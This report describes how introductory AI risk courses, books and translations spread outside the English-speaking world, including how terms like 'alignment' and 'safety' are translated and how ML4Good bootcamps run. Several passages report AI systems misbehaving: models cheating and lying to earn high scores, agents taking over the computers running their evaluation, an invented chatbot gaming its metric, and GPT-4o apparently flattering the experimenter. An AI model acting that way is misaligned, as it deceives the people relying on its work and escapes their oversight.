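# Introductory AI risk courses and translations outside the English-speaking world

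## How introductory AI risk courses spread beyond English

Introductory courses on AI risk teach newcomers how advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. They include in-person reading groups, online classes, university modules and bootcamps. People in Britain and the United States wrote most of the early teaching material, in English and largely for each other. Many courses elsewhere derive from one English reading list, AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), which began at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Organisers abroad have since translated it, taught it in English to local groups, rebuilt it inside universities and research centres, or argued that it has the wrong starting point.

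### The argument that the courses teach

AI systems are growing more capable, and developers may one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Developers would train such a system by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, not by writing its goals in by hand, and they have no dependable way to check what it has learned to pursue. Someone could use a very capable system to cause harm, or the system could pursue something nobody intended and people could no longer correct it or shut it down. Alignment means trying to make a system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. AI Safety Fundamentals' *The Need For Work On Technical AI Alignment*, a plain-language introduction for newcomers, describes existential catastrophe as a plausible result of failure.

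Richard Ngo, who compiled the AGISF alignment curriculum, distinguishes two ways training can produce the wrong goal. In reward misspecification, developers reward something other than what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that correlated with high scores in training, and pursues it in new situations. Ngo compares this to evolution, which led humans to care about proxies for genetic fitness rather than fitness itself. To explain how a wrong goal could lead to catastrophe, the curriculum uses a 2014 argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known as instrumental convergence, that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

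Much of the argument depends on that link, which is disputable. It fits a system that plans far ahead much better than one that does not. Ngo has students discuss whether an AGI that cared only about the near future would seek power at all.

In 2022 students learned about reward misspecification mainly through simple simulated environments, but teachers now have more examples to use. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures by Paul Christiano, who co-invented the human-feedback training that made ChatGPT possible. Christiano holds that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. He also cites the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers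 running their evaluation. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The cheating is better classroom material than this estimate because researchers can observe it, while the estimate is one expert's judgement.

### AGISF and BlueDot Impact

Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind and later worked on governance at OpenAI. His curriculum includes some of his own writing, but it mostly guides readers through other people's papers, blog posts and lectures. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi recalls that he began running the courses in 2021 because he had spent four years getting to the front of the field and thought newcomers needed a faster way in.

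In the 2022 version, participants joined groups of four to six, matched by how much they already knew. Each week they spent about two hours on the core readings and one exercise, then met a facilitator for an hour and a half of discussion. An optional opening week covered machine learning. The next three weeks covered AGI, misaligned goals, and how those goals might lead to disaster. The second half covered remedies: training on human feedback, breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check, and interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. The last week of readings covered mathematical theories of agency, governance and careers, and a project followed. Participants needed some statistics and mathematical notation but no machine learning. However, the organisers wrote in *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* that they were most excited about people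 in a strong position to pursue technical alignment research, such as software engineers and students of technical subjects.

A reading list with a discussion guide is easy to copy. By 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) was giving local groups the AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) course, along with a version in which participants do all the reading during a two-hour session. Participants needed only a room, a facilitator and good English to take the course.

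Bernardi and his colleagues founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 to run the courses full time. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the organisation had 400 participants in its first AI safety course that year and had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026, when it moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco. The usual starting point is now BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour course taken over five days or five weeks, in groups of about eight on Zoom. It covers the race between developers, the drivers of progress, pathways to harm and possible strategies, and includes a session on objections. The nearest successor to AGISF is BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a 30-hour course for researchers, engineers and promising people early in their careers. Early on, it still covers specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly chosen reward, and BlueDot Impact's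 *Unit 1* now also lists an article on frontier models that do this.

BlueDot teaches its courses in English. Its course pages offer no other language, and its rules for local organisers mention no official translation. Those rules, set out in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* (Landes, 2026), let groups use and adapt the curricula without asking, provided that they credit BlueDot and do not pass their course off as BlueDot's own. But BlueDot does not own many of the linked readings, so a translator may need permission from each owner.

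Most of the money for spreading these courses comes from, or close to, effective altruism (EA), a movement centred in Britain and the United States whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with EA, recommended a grant of $25,649,888 over three years to BlueDot, more than a third of the $71 million that BlueDot reports having raised in all. The foundation Good Ventures, which publishes the grant in *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*, dates it to June 2025 and lists $954,911 in the same month for ML4Good, which runs bootcamps in many countries. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, according to GiveWell, and EA's opportunities board advertises its *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*.

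### Four ways of taking the material abroad

An invented lesson on reward misspecification makes the options easier to compare. A telephone company trains a chatbot to handle complaints. The company wants problems solved, but solved problems are hard to count, so it gives the chatbot one point for every complaint closed. If 100 complaints arrive, a chatbot that works through them properly solves and closes 60, earning 60 points. A chatbot that closes every complaint immediately earns 100 points but solves only 10, by luck. Training favours the higher score, so the company ends up with the chatbot that solves fewer problems. The teacher then asks the class to imagine the same mistake in a system that is far more capable than its owners and that they can no longer switch off.

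Translation puts that lesson into another language without changing its content. In the invented case, a Brazilian translator keeps the telephone company, the arithmetic and the final leap to loss of control, but has to find a Portuguese word for "misspecification". This approach is appealing because students in São Paulo and Cambridge can argue about the same text. In a real attempt, described in *Translation of BlueDot Impact's AI alignment curriculum into Portuguese*, Marques de Oliveira put the curriculum at about 177,000 words and worked mostly by correcting machine translation. He had BlueDot's permission, and for 57 of the pieces in the curriculum he had either an author's consent or a suitable licence. The source text also keeps changing. An earlier outline of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* had units on gradual disempowerment and the collapse of critical infrastructure. BlueDot Impact's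 newest outline lists loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse as the pathways to harm, and includes a session on the Hugging Face incident.

Local organisers can teach in English instead of translating the course. In this version of the example, the invented class meets in Nairobi, reads the original text and discusses it in English and Swahili. One member brings up a mobile-money helpline that treated her the same way. The course stays current at almost no cost, and its graduates can apply for jobs and fellowships abroad in the language they studied in. But people who read English slowly drop out early or never apply.

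A third option is to build the course inside a national institution, as the French centre CeSIA has done with universities. In this version, the invented lesson is part of a machine-learning module at an engineering school. The lecturer uses R for complaints closed and U for complaints solved, and students train a small model, plot R rising while U falls, and take an exam on the material. Such a course carries academic credit and continues after its founding volunteers leave, but the lecturer has to fit a syllabus and satisfy colleagues. The policy content also has to change with the country. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an American course derived from AGISF, has a governance week on tort law, the regulation of computing power and US export controls on China. Little of that would be useful to a civil servant in Paris, and the export controls would be an awkward topic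 to start with in Beijing.

Some critics would replace the framing, meaning the risk, cause and remedy that a course puts first. Their version of the invented lesson begins with the customers. The company dismissed its call-centre staff, chose a measure that made its accounts look good and left people in poor districts without working phones. The arithmetic is the same, but the cause is now the company's incentives and the remedy is a regulator with the power to fine it. Students can check such harms against their own lives, which is an advantage, but they may finish the lesson without having heard of loss of control. Courses that start from another framing can also spread widely. UNITAR's *Free online course AI and human rights now available 20 new languages* describes a United Nations course that first appeared in five languages and was then translated by young volunteers into twenty more,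 including Albanian and Ukrainian.

Organisers mix these methods. For instance, a study group at the University of São Paulo's Ribeirão Preto campus used Marques de Oliveira's translation of BlueDot's governance course.

### What divides the approaches

The Brazilian evidence is mixed on whether language is the main obstacle, as people who favour translation believe. A study group at the Getúlio Vargas Foundation in Rio chose the English alignment course, with machine translation to help. Of its 12 regular members, four told Marques de Oliveira that a translated text would improve their understanding by 50%, and four said 10%. When he had finished the translation, the online programme meant to use it had not started and the Ribeirão Preto group seemed inactive, so a shortage of Portuguese text was evidently not the only thing holding the courses back. But the 12 members in Rio already attended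 an English-language reading group, so their answers are weak evidence about people whom English kept away.

If framing is the obstacle, even a perfect translation will not remove it. Fluent English readers can also find the subject inaccessible. *A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate*, a commentary in Singapore's The Straits Times, complains of jargon such as "recursive self-improvement" and "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the odds of catastrophe. But a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria found a usable framing in the English version of one course, writing in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course* that it had treated AGI as a matter of incentives, coordination failures and institutional capacity.

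Organisers also disagree about whom to teach. AGISF sought future researchers, and BlueDot still does. Landes will pay for an official local cohort only where enough applicants pass the standard selection, and he invites independent groups to report their standout participants. English is a tolerable filter for that audience, since anyone who joins the field will have to read its papers in English anyway, but it is a bad filter for the general public. Public-facing efforts include BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI*, a 90-minute course that requires no technical background, and a month-long camp in Berkeley for nearly 60 makers of short videos, which Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes. A course that produces three alignment researchers and one that leaves 3,000 voters better informed could both be considered successful, but there is no common measure for ranking them.

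The remaining dispute is over effective altruism (EA), whose funders and volunteers made much of the early spread possible and whose preferences shaped it. Marques de Oliveira sought $7,000 and raised $3,300, nearly all of it from one donor who knew the EA funding world. An EA fund had already turned the application down, and the donor explained that Open Philanthropy had moved away from funding part-time and individual translators towards larger projects.

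The association with EA may also mean that students have to go through the movement to reach the subject. In *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one contributor argued for translating AGISF into Mandarin before general EA material, because a reader who starts from wanting to do good has to accept EA's ideas, then the importance of alignment, before looking for a way to work on it. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, later became an example of a more thorough separation between the subject and the movement.

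## Translating the English texts, and what happens to their key terms

### The case for translation

People who favour translation think that the argument for AI risk holds everywhere. A developer in Hangzhou who rewards the wrong behaviour gets a system with the wrong goal, just as a developer in California would. In *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued that a military power that understood the problem would not want an unaligned AGI, just as it would not want a bridge that might fall down. If the argument does hold everywhere, students in Wuhan and Cambridge need the same explanation, and the main obstacle is that the texts are in English.

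Direct translation suits some parts of a course better than others. An explanation of reward misspecification or goal misgeneralisation doesn't depend on where the reader lives, but a week on American tort law is less relevant to readers in other countries. AGISF's alignment curriculum was mostly technical, so it suited direct translation better than the strategy and governance courses that followed.

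*Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, a discussion from 2022, includes a practical case for translating AGISF before general EA texts. It opens with the observation that China had a strong AI industry and more than 1.4 billion people, while most alignment organisations addressed English speakers. The case for translating AGISF first was a reply to a proposal that covered only general EA ideas and had recently won a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. On this view, even a Mandarin speaker who read the advice of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, and decided to work on alignment would find almost no structured way to learn the subject. Students also did not need to know about longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in present decisions, as long as they understood why AI might be extremely dangerous and why powerful systems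 might arrive soon.

That is a good argument about what to translate first, but a weaker one for expecting a translated course to succeed. A course also needs facilitators who can answer questions in Mandarin, and with no Mandarin course available, the first facilitators would have had to learn the subject some other way. Another contributor raised a problem specific to China, where translators have to keep the material from being censored online.

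*Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd 2018) is the best-known case for delay. Todd, who led 80,000 Hours, had spent a year looking into effective altruism in China. He warned of "lock-in", meaning that a bad first translation is hard to undo because websites, press articles and first impressions last for years. The first Chinese phrase used for "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by a single character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. Todd wanted organisers to build a small community through personal contact, test texts on its members and publish only afterwards. He also preferred new writing to translation. He suggested that a Chinese introduction might quote Mozi, who wrote about universal concern around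 400 BC, where an English one quotes the philosopher Peter Singer.

Todd was writing about a whole movement, and people disagree about how far his warning applies to AI safety. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion thought it applied just as strongly to AI safety as EA presents it, while one on the EA Forum thought alignment texts might be safer to translate than general EA ones. The second view seems more plausible for courses. An organiser who replied to Todd observed that leaders of local groups mostly wanted material to share with their own members rather than to broadcast. A poor word for "alignment" is also easier to correct in a weekly course than on the cover of a printed book. Todd later wrote that he might have been too negative about smaller, culturally closer countries, though he still wanted a capable team of native speakers in charge.

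### Books, lectures and newsletters

Books have been translated more widely than courses. The most widely translated one in these sources is Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), an introduction to the problem of keeping control of AI. Jeanmaire, who worked at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced the Chinese edition, published by CITIC. According to a Concordia AI analyst who joined the EA Forum discussion, its endorsers included Huang Tiejun, a member of a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, and Zhang Hongjiang, then chair of the Beijing Academy of AI, one of the country's leading laboratories. Zhang also discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at a major Chinese conference.

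Besides contributing a line to a book jacket, Huang wrote an article in 2021 with Gao Wen, another member of the committee, and other colleagues on the risks of AGI and possible countermeasures. They summarised approaches to alignment from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, acknowledged that AGI safety had received relatively little attention in China, and recommended that Chinese policymakers study the international discussion. Support like this gives a subject a respectability that a volunteer reading group cannot, but it did not redirect research at once. The same analyst said in early 2022 that many Chinese safety researchers still worked on robustness (reliable behaviour under unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability rather than on how to specify a system's goals.

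Other editions followed quickly. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) lists a Ukrainian edition from Bookchef in 2020 and three more from 2021: Turkish (Buzdağı Yayınevi), Korean (Gimm-Young) and Japanese (Misuzu Shobo). The Ukrainian title is a literal translation, "Compatible with a Human", and the Turkish one is closer to "Artificial Intelligence for Humanity". The Korean title is a question, roughly "How shall we make an AI that coexists with people?" The Japanese and Chinese editions share the title *AI新生*, which suggests a new life or rebirth. Only the Turkish and Ukrainian titles kept the original subtitle's reference to a problem of control. Japanese readers who see only the title could reasonably take the book for a celebration of AI, although the text makes the same argument as the original.

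Publishers can profit from translating books but not free reading lists, so a course organiser has to find the translator, the money and the permissions alone. According to a contributor to the LessWrong discussion, a local publisher normally decides that a book will sell, buys the rights and hires a translator. Someone who wants a translation can help by persuading a publisher that readers exist, for instance by offering to buy 1,000 copies. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* credits a growing group of people working on China and global priorities with supporting the Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* and of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, which appeared as *危崖* ("dangerous cliff").

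Foreign publishers arranged translations of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, as part of their rights deals. Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had to find its own translators for the online supplement, which it expected to be 150,000 to 300,000 words long. Before publication, it sought help with eight languages in which the book was due to appear: Italian, Spanish, Dutch, Korean, Mandarin, Vietnamese, Russian and Bulgarian. French and German were not yet on the list. MIRI expected to pay professionals but found commercial services expensive for a text of that length, and warned that some languages might get no supplement.

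Volunteers translated the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of new research, into Mandarin, and the Chinese editions later appeared directly on the English newsletter's website. Concordia organised what it described as the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Paul Christiano, the physicist Max Tegmark, the author Brian Christian and the researchers Rohin Shah, David Krueger and Jacob Steinhardt. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* was already available in Mandarin. By 2022, a Chinese reader could find several books, a newsletter and some lectures, but no course with a weekly sequence of readings, exercises and discussion.

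Original work has probably reached more people than translation. The French centre CeSIA advised YouTubers who were already popular in France, and one of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month. No translated reading list has come close to that number, though watching a video takes much less commitment than taking a course.

### A machine translation into seventeen languages

If money is the obstacle to translating a course, language models ought to remove it. *Translating Everything with LLMs* describes an experiment to see whether Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, could cheaply translate AI safety writing into every major language. The experiment began with one essay, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), which argues that people should close the gates to AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead. The essay was a demanding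 test because it is full of jargon and, by Aguirre's estimate, takes two to three hours to read.

The experimenter chose the languages more for political influence than for number of readers. The rough criteria were a major role in the semiconductor supply chain, a seat on the United Nations Security Council in 2026, or one of the ten largest military budgets in NATO. The resulting list has nine official EU languages (Danish, Dutch, French, German, Greek, Italian, Latvian, Polish and Spanish) and eight others: Arabic, Hebrew, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Russian and Turkish. It excludes Hindi, Portuguese and Swahili, so the results are of little use to organisers in Mumbai, São Paulo or Nairobi.

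Claude wrote the software as well as the translations. It first read the whole essay and produced a short summary and a glossary of important terms with their translations. It then translated one chapter at a time, using the same summary and glossary, and the software joined the chapters. Without the glossary, Claude could have picked a different word for "alignment" in each chapter. But a glossary also spreads a bad choice through the whole text, and it did not always keep terms consistent. In Danish, Claude switched between the English word and a Danish one.

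Some chapters came out incomplete because the experimenter had capped the output at about 16,000 tokens a chapter. Tokens are the short chunks of characters in which language models process text, and the same passage takes many more of them in some languages than in others. The first chapter took 1,051 tokens in English, 1,464 in Spanish, 2,541 in Arabic and 3,309 in Greek. If these ratios hold for other chapters, a Spanish translation would reach the cap when the English original was about 11,500 tokens long, and a Greek one when it was about 5,100. Raising the cap is an easy fix, but someone has to notice the problem first, and a Greek student without the English original might just think the chapter ended oddly.

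The experimenter read the Dutch version and found it fine but clunky. Better prompts had not fixed the clunkiness, though the experimenter had not tried very hard. Friends looked over three other versions. The Polish reader thought the translation pretty good overall and quite readable, apart from some awkward passages. One of these was the central slogan, "closing the gates to AGI", which became something like closing them "before AGI" in one place and "for AGI" in another. The French reader found the content intact but the prose unpleasant and a little soulless, and would probably have recognised it as machine work in a blind test. The Greek reader said the literal meaning was accurate, but that Claude had translated idioms word for word and no Greek would write that way.

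These results are encouraging for an experiment that cost $45, or less than $3 a language, but they are limited. People checked only four of the seventeen languages, informally, and nobody tested whether readers of the translation understood the argument as well as readers of the original. For a second opinion on the remaining languages, the experimenter had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, criticise each translation. Every critique included suggested improvements followed by reassurance that the text was mostly fine, which the experimenter suspected was flattery.

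Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a newer model. Several generations of stronger models have appeared since, so the complaints about stiff prose may well be out of date. At an assumed 1,500 words an hour, a careful reader would still need nearly 120 hours to check all 177,000 words of Marques de Oliveira's Portuguese curriculum against the original. A volunteer who spent three months in 2022 working on German translations of longtermist texts also found that proofreading took the most time, and that people who knew the ideas had to do it. In a small comparison, a translator working with a machine draft produced a clearly better text than the machine alone.

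Because of the same difficulty, MIRI would not publish a translation made by a language model alone, though it accepted that professional translators might use models to work faster. It did not want to send thousands of readers to hundreds of pages it could not vouch for. That standard makes sense for an organisation putting its name to a book, but a study group of eight can take more risks. If the alternative is no text, a clumsy draft and a facilitator who knows the English original are probably good enough, provided someone has decided how to translate the key terms.

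### Finding a word for "alignment"

The experiment's clearest errors were in those terms. Where a language had a Wikipedia article on "alignment", Claude usually chose the word that article uses. Polish and Russian were exceptions. The table lists the main choices that *Translating Everything with LLMs* reports. The glosses are approximate because the experimenter could not read most of these languages and relied partly on GPT-4o and friends.

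| Language | Word | Ordinary sense | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | wyrównanie | levelling, equalising, settling accounts | Claude's translation |
| Polish | dostosowywanie | making something suitable for a purpose | Preferred by Polish EA members after a long debate |
| Polish | zgodność | compliance, consistency | Wikipedia |
| Polish | wychowywanie | upbringing, the shaping of character | A government document |
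| Russian | выравнивание | levelling, equalising | Claude's translation |
| Russian | согласование | closer to coordination | Wikipedia |
| Malay | penjajaran | lining things up physically | Claude's translation |
| Indonesian | penyelarasan | bringing into harmony | Wikipedia |

The choice of translation can change what students learn from the invented telephone company in the previous section. Its chatbot closed every complaint without solving most of them, so it was misaligned even though it complied perfectly with its scoring rule. A Polish student who knows alignment only as *zgodność*, or compliance, might conclude that the chatbot was a success, which is the mistake the lesson is meant to prevent.

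Claude's own choice, *wyrównanie*, also misleads, but in a different way. Poles use it in the phrase for equal opportunity, so a reader could think AI alignment is about treating people fairly. *Dostosowywanie* is the safest of the four, although it could also describe adjusting a product to suit a customer. Claude listed it in its glossary as a second choice but never used it in the translation. *Wychowywanie*, which refers to raising children, is the most interesting because it implies a theory of how to solve the problem. Raising children mostly works, but children share much of their parents' biology and social instincts. An introductory course is supposed to leave open whether training shapes an AI system in a similar way.

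The Polish reader called the translation quite readable even though its central technical term was wrong, so readability is a poor test of a translated course. A facilitator who skims a fluent draft will catch odd idioms but may well miss a mistranslated term that changes the argument.

The harm done by imperfect translations of key terms is easy to exaggerate. "Alignment" is hardly self-explanatory in English, where newcomers are more likely to know it from car wheels or page margins. A teacher can make almost any word work by defining it in the first lesson and returning to the chatbot example whenever students get lost. Students without a teacher have more trouble. A Polish student who meets *zgodność* in an encyclopedia, *dostosowywanie* in a study group and *wychowywanie* in a government document may not realise that all three refer to one field, and will have trouble searching for more.

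Some writers avoid the problem by using an older name. The title of the Indonesian Wikipedia article translates as "AI control problem", and the Russian and Arabic articles have similar titles. This name is easier to understand and connects directly to loss of control, the outcome the courses warn about. But control and alignment are different remedies. A company might restrain a system with bad goals, or might give good goals to a system it could not restrain. A course that calls the whole subject "control" needs a second word to explain that distinction.

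Claude left "alignment" in English in the Dutch and German versions. This helps students find the research literature and avoids misleading associations with everyday words, but it also gives general readers the impression that the subject belongs to foreigners and specialists. The English word is probably the better choice for a course aimed at future researchers, while a public lecture needs a plain phrase in the local language.

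Aguirre's pun on the letters of AGI was also hard to translate. He redefines artificial general intelligence as *autonomous* general intelligence and says that the dangerous systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so the initials summarize his argument. The French words *autonomie*, *généralité* and *intelligence* keep the same initials. In Polish, generality is *ogólność*, which changes the initials to A-O-I, and the Polish reader found this strange without some reference to the English. The Dutch version used *algemene toepasbaarheid*, or general applicability, which gives two As and no G. Mandarin has no initials to match.

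The diagram was no easier to translate. Claude produced one with accurate Dutch text in the wrong places, and GPT-4o produced a handsome one with spelling mistakes. Both models used the unnatural word *generaliteit* to keep the G, and the experimenter went back to the English diagram. A human teacher would solve all this in one sentence, by telling students that the three English words begin with A, G and I. Even a faithful translation needs this small adaptation.

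As a remedy, the experimenter proposes a glossary for each language, drawn up once and shared across projects. This is a good idea, and writing one would take little work. A few dozen terms, each with a definition and an example of what it does *not* mean, would help most study groups more than another machine-translated essay. Judging by the Polish debate, agreeing on the terms takes longer than writing the glossary, which only helps if Wikipedia editors, officials and course organisers are willing to use it.

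### Safety, security, sécurité and anquan

English speakers in the field distinguish safety from security, though not always consistently. Safety usually means preventing a system from causing harm by accident or through its own behaviour, while security usually means protecting it from people who want to steal or misuse it. Many languages divide these meanings differently or use one word for both.

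CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA) explains to English readers that "safety" usually becomes *sécurité* in French and "security" becomes *sûreté*. France's nuclear industry does something close to the reverse. *Sûreté nucléaire*, which is part of the nuclear regulator's name, refers to preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, while *sécurité nucléaire* is a broader term that also covers protection against malicious acts. CeSIA's usage is a reasonable convention for AI, but a French nuclear engineer taking an AI course will need to be told about it. People who teach AI risk often use the nuclear comparison, so the confusion is likely to come up.

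A French document from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, blurs the distinction between safety and security. *Exemple de Cadre de Sécurité et de Sûreté* is a sample policy that an AI developer could adapt to deal with catastrophic risks. METR had a language model translate it from English and warns that it may contain errors. The title has a separate word for each term, but the summary uses *sécurité* for both. It lists "mesures d'atténuation de sécurité", which are safety measures such as filtering training data and monitoring what a model produces, and then "mesures de sécurité", which are security measures such as encrypting the model to prevent theft. Readers have to work out the difference from the examples. "Loss of control" is translated as *perte de contrôle*, which keeps the English meaning.

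Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Translators into English have to choose one, and their choice affects how foreigners understand Chinese policy. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), the official English version used "safety", while translations of some earlier documents had used "security". Western readers who worry about loss of control had reason to welcome the change.

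The English wording is limited evidence of what officials meant, because it shows how they chose to present the policy abroad, and the Chinese word could have carried either meaning. The surrounding text is better evidence. The Committee placed AI alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, as a matter of both national security and public safety. An accompanying study guide for party members said that development must not come at the expense of safety. These passages suggest serious concern about large-scale harm, but they do not show that officials had the same harms in mind as an alignment researcher.

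TC260, the Chinese body that writes cybersecurity standards, has used *anquan* for quite different lists of dangers. Its technical document of February 2024 on generative AI covers content that violates core socialist values, along with discrimination and commercial violations. Its governance framework of September 2024 discusses biological and cyber misuse and loss of control. Most Chinese developers are more familiar with the first list, because anyone who offers a chatbot to the public has to register it with the government, and registration includes an assessment against questions on those risks. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. An engineer who signs up for a course on AI *anquan* could reasonably expect help with registration.

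Teachers can deal with this by naming the harm in the course title. "How people could lose control of an AI system" is longer than "AI safety" but much harder to mistake for a class on content moderation. Diplomats and academics have tried a more formal approach. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy drew up parallel glossaries of AI terms so that each side would know what the other meant. Course organisers could use the same method, even where the entries don't suit beginners.

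### Whether the students already read English

The simplest objection to this work is that the people who matter can already read the originals. The person who asked on LessWrong for a Chinese translation of *Human Compatible* immediately raised this objection, suggesting that the most influential Chinese researchers might have to be fluent in English anyway to follow the literature and use the tools. Huang and Gao's example gives this some support. Whatever language they read them in, they knew *Superintelligence* and the technical paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* well enough to cite both, and they did not need a translated course.

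But they wrote their own article summarising Bostrom for Chinese readers, which they would have had less reason to do if everyone who mattered read English easily. Senior scientists may not need translations, but the officials they advise and the students they teach often do.

Experience in Brazil is also consistent with the objection. One Brazilian member of the EA movement reported that most of the others had discovered it through the original English sources, often while studying abroad, and that the Portuguese translations had been useful mainly for helping them connect. Like the survey in Rio, this account leaves out people who never joined because they couldn't follow the English material. As an invented example, suppose that a university has 1,000 engineering students, that 300 of them read English comfortably, and that 2% of any group would join a course they could follow. The English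 course would get six members, all of whom would tell a surveyor that English was no problem. A translated course could reach the other 700 students and gain 14 more members, but a survey of the original six would not reveal this.

The Dutch edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a better test, because educated Dutch people read English about as well as anyone on the continent. When MIRI asked for Dutch translators, one reader questioned the need, and another replied that many well-educated Dutch people can read English but find a whole book in it a chore. The publisher evidently expected enough people to prefer a Dutch edition to make it worth producing. If there is a market for translation in the Netherlands, there is probably a need for it in places where English is less common. Demand for a translated book doesn't establish demand for a translated course, though, and MIRI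 itself put Dutch and Bulgarian near the bottom of its priorities.

The objection is strongest for people who want to become alignment researchers. They will have to read new papers in English within months, so a translated course only postpones the difficulty. The objection is much weaker for civil servants, journalists and students who are still deciding whether the subject is worth their time, because taking a first course in a second language requires a lot of effort before they have a reason to make it. Concordia's lecture series addressed that group sensibly. Most of its speakers worked in English, but Concordia translated several alignment texts into Chinese to persuade people to come.

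## One bootcamp curriculum taught in many countries

### The case for keeping the course in English

The first argument for teaching abroad in English is that it prepares future researchers for the work as well as explaining it. Organisers who take this view use the same curriculum everywhere and find local people to support it. They need a coordinator who knows the city, a venue, a way to reach promising students and someone to stay in touch with them afterwards.

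Mixed cohorts strengthen the argument for teaching in a shared language. *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, a participant's account of a bootcamp that ML4Good held in September 2025, describes a cohort of 14 people from Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, China and Japan. A course taught in Japanese or Indonesian would have excluded most of them.

A single language also makes the material easy to update, since one new lecture in English serves every camp, and it lets a country with no experienced teacher borrow one from abroad. Much of a technical camp is spent writing programs in Python, whose commands are English words in every country.

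Teaching one curriculum in many countries works better for coding exercises than for lessons on regulation, and it relies on suitable students being able to follow an intensive course in English. ML4Good is the best test of this approach because it has taught the same curriculum on four continents.

### Cutting down MLAB

ML4Good took much of its technical material from MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp. Redwood Research, an alignment research organisation, ran MLAB in Berkeley in January and August 2022 and then discontinued it. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021) says the organisers expected to invite about 20 "technically talented effective altruists" for three weeks, with all expenses paid. In the end, 28 people took part.

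According to Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, on top of lectures and readings. They began with a program that draws images, to practice handling large arrays of numbers. They then rebuilt ResNet, an image-recognition network, and in the second week two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. The third week covered reinforcement learning and ways of splitting a large model across several processors.

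Some participants were surprised that the main curriculum contained so little about alignment. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who designed it with Ned Ruggeri, thought alignment research on real systems needed basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general. Redwood could also use graduates with those skills, and hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first camp.

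Redwood paid for flights and offered help with visas, but some people still could not attend its camp in California. *ML summer bootcamp reflection Aalto EA Finland* is by an organiser who wanted to attend MLAB, could not for visa reasons, and decided to recreate it in Finland. The organisers had the modest goal of getting at least one participant to start working in AI safety within 12 to 18 months.

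EffiSciences, a French non-profit founded in January 2022, had a similar idea. It wanted to direct scientific research in France towards AI safety, biological risks and climate change, and by June 2022 it was recruiting for its first Machine Learning for Good camp. In a 2023 report on the first year of its AI safety work, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet explain why they made their camp much shorter than MLAB. They believed that most of a camp's effect came from getting people started in the field rather than from teaching them a lot of machine learning, and that study groups and hackathons could continue the teaching afterwards.

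MLAB had 120 hours of programming, spread over three weeks of five eight-hour days. ML4Good cut this to well under 70 hours, with about seven hours a day during the first part of a ten-day camp. The French camps cost about €900 per participant, which Dana and colleagues call far cheaper than MLAB.

EffiSciences' first attempt to continue the teaching after its camps went badly. In November 2022 it set up four study groups of five students, most of whom had already been to a camp. The groups ran themselves and could ask for help, but rarely did. Those that met online soon stopped meeting, and some members lost motivation and gave up. Weekly in-person meetings, held on Fridays at the École normale supérieure in Paris, did better, growing from a couple of people to about 15. A short camp makes sense if participants keep learning together afterwards, but a cohort from seven countries cannot meet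 in person every week.

### Ten days in a rented lodge

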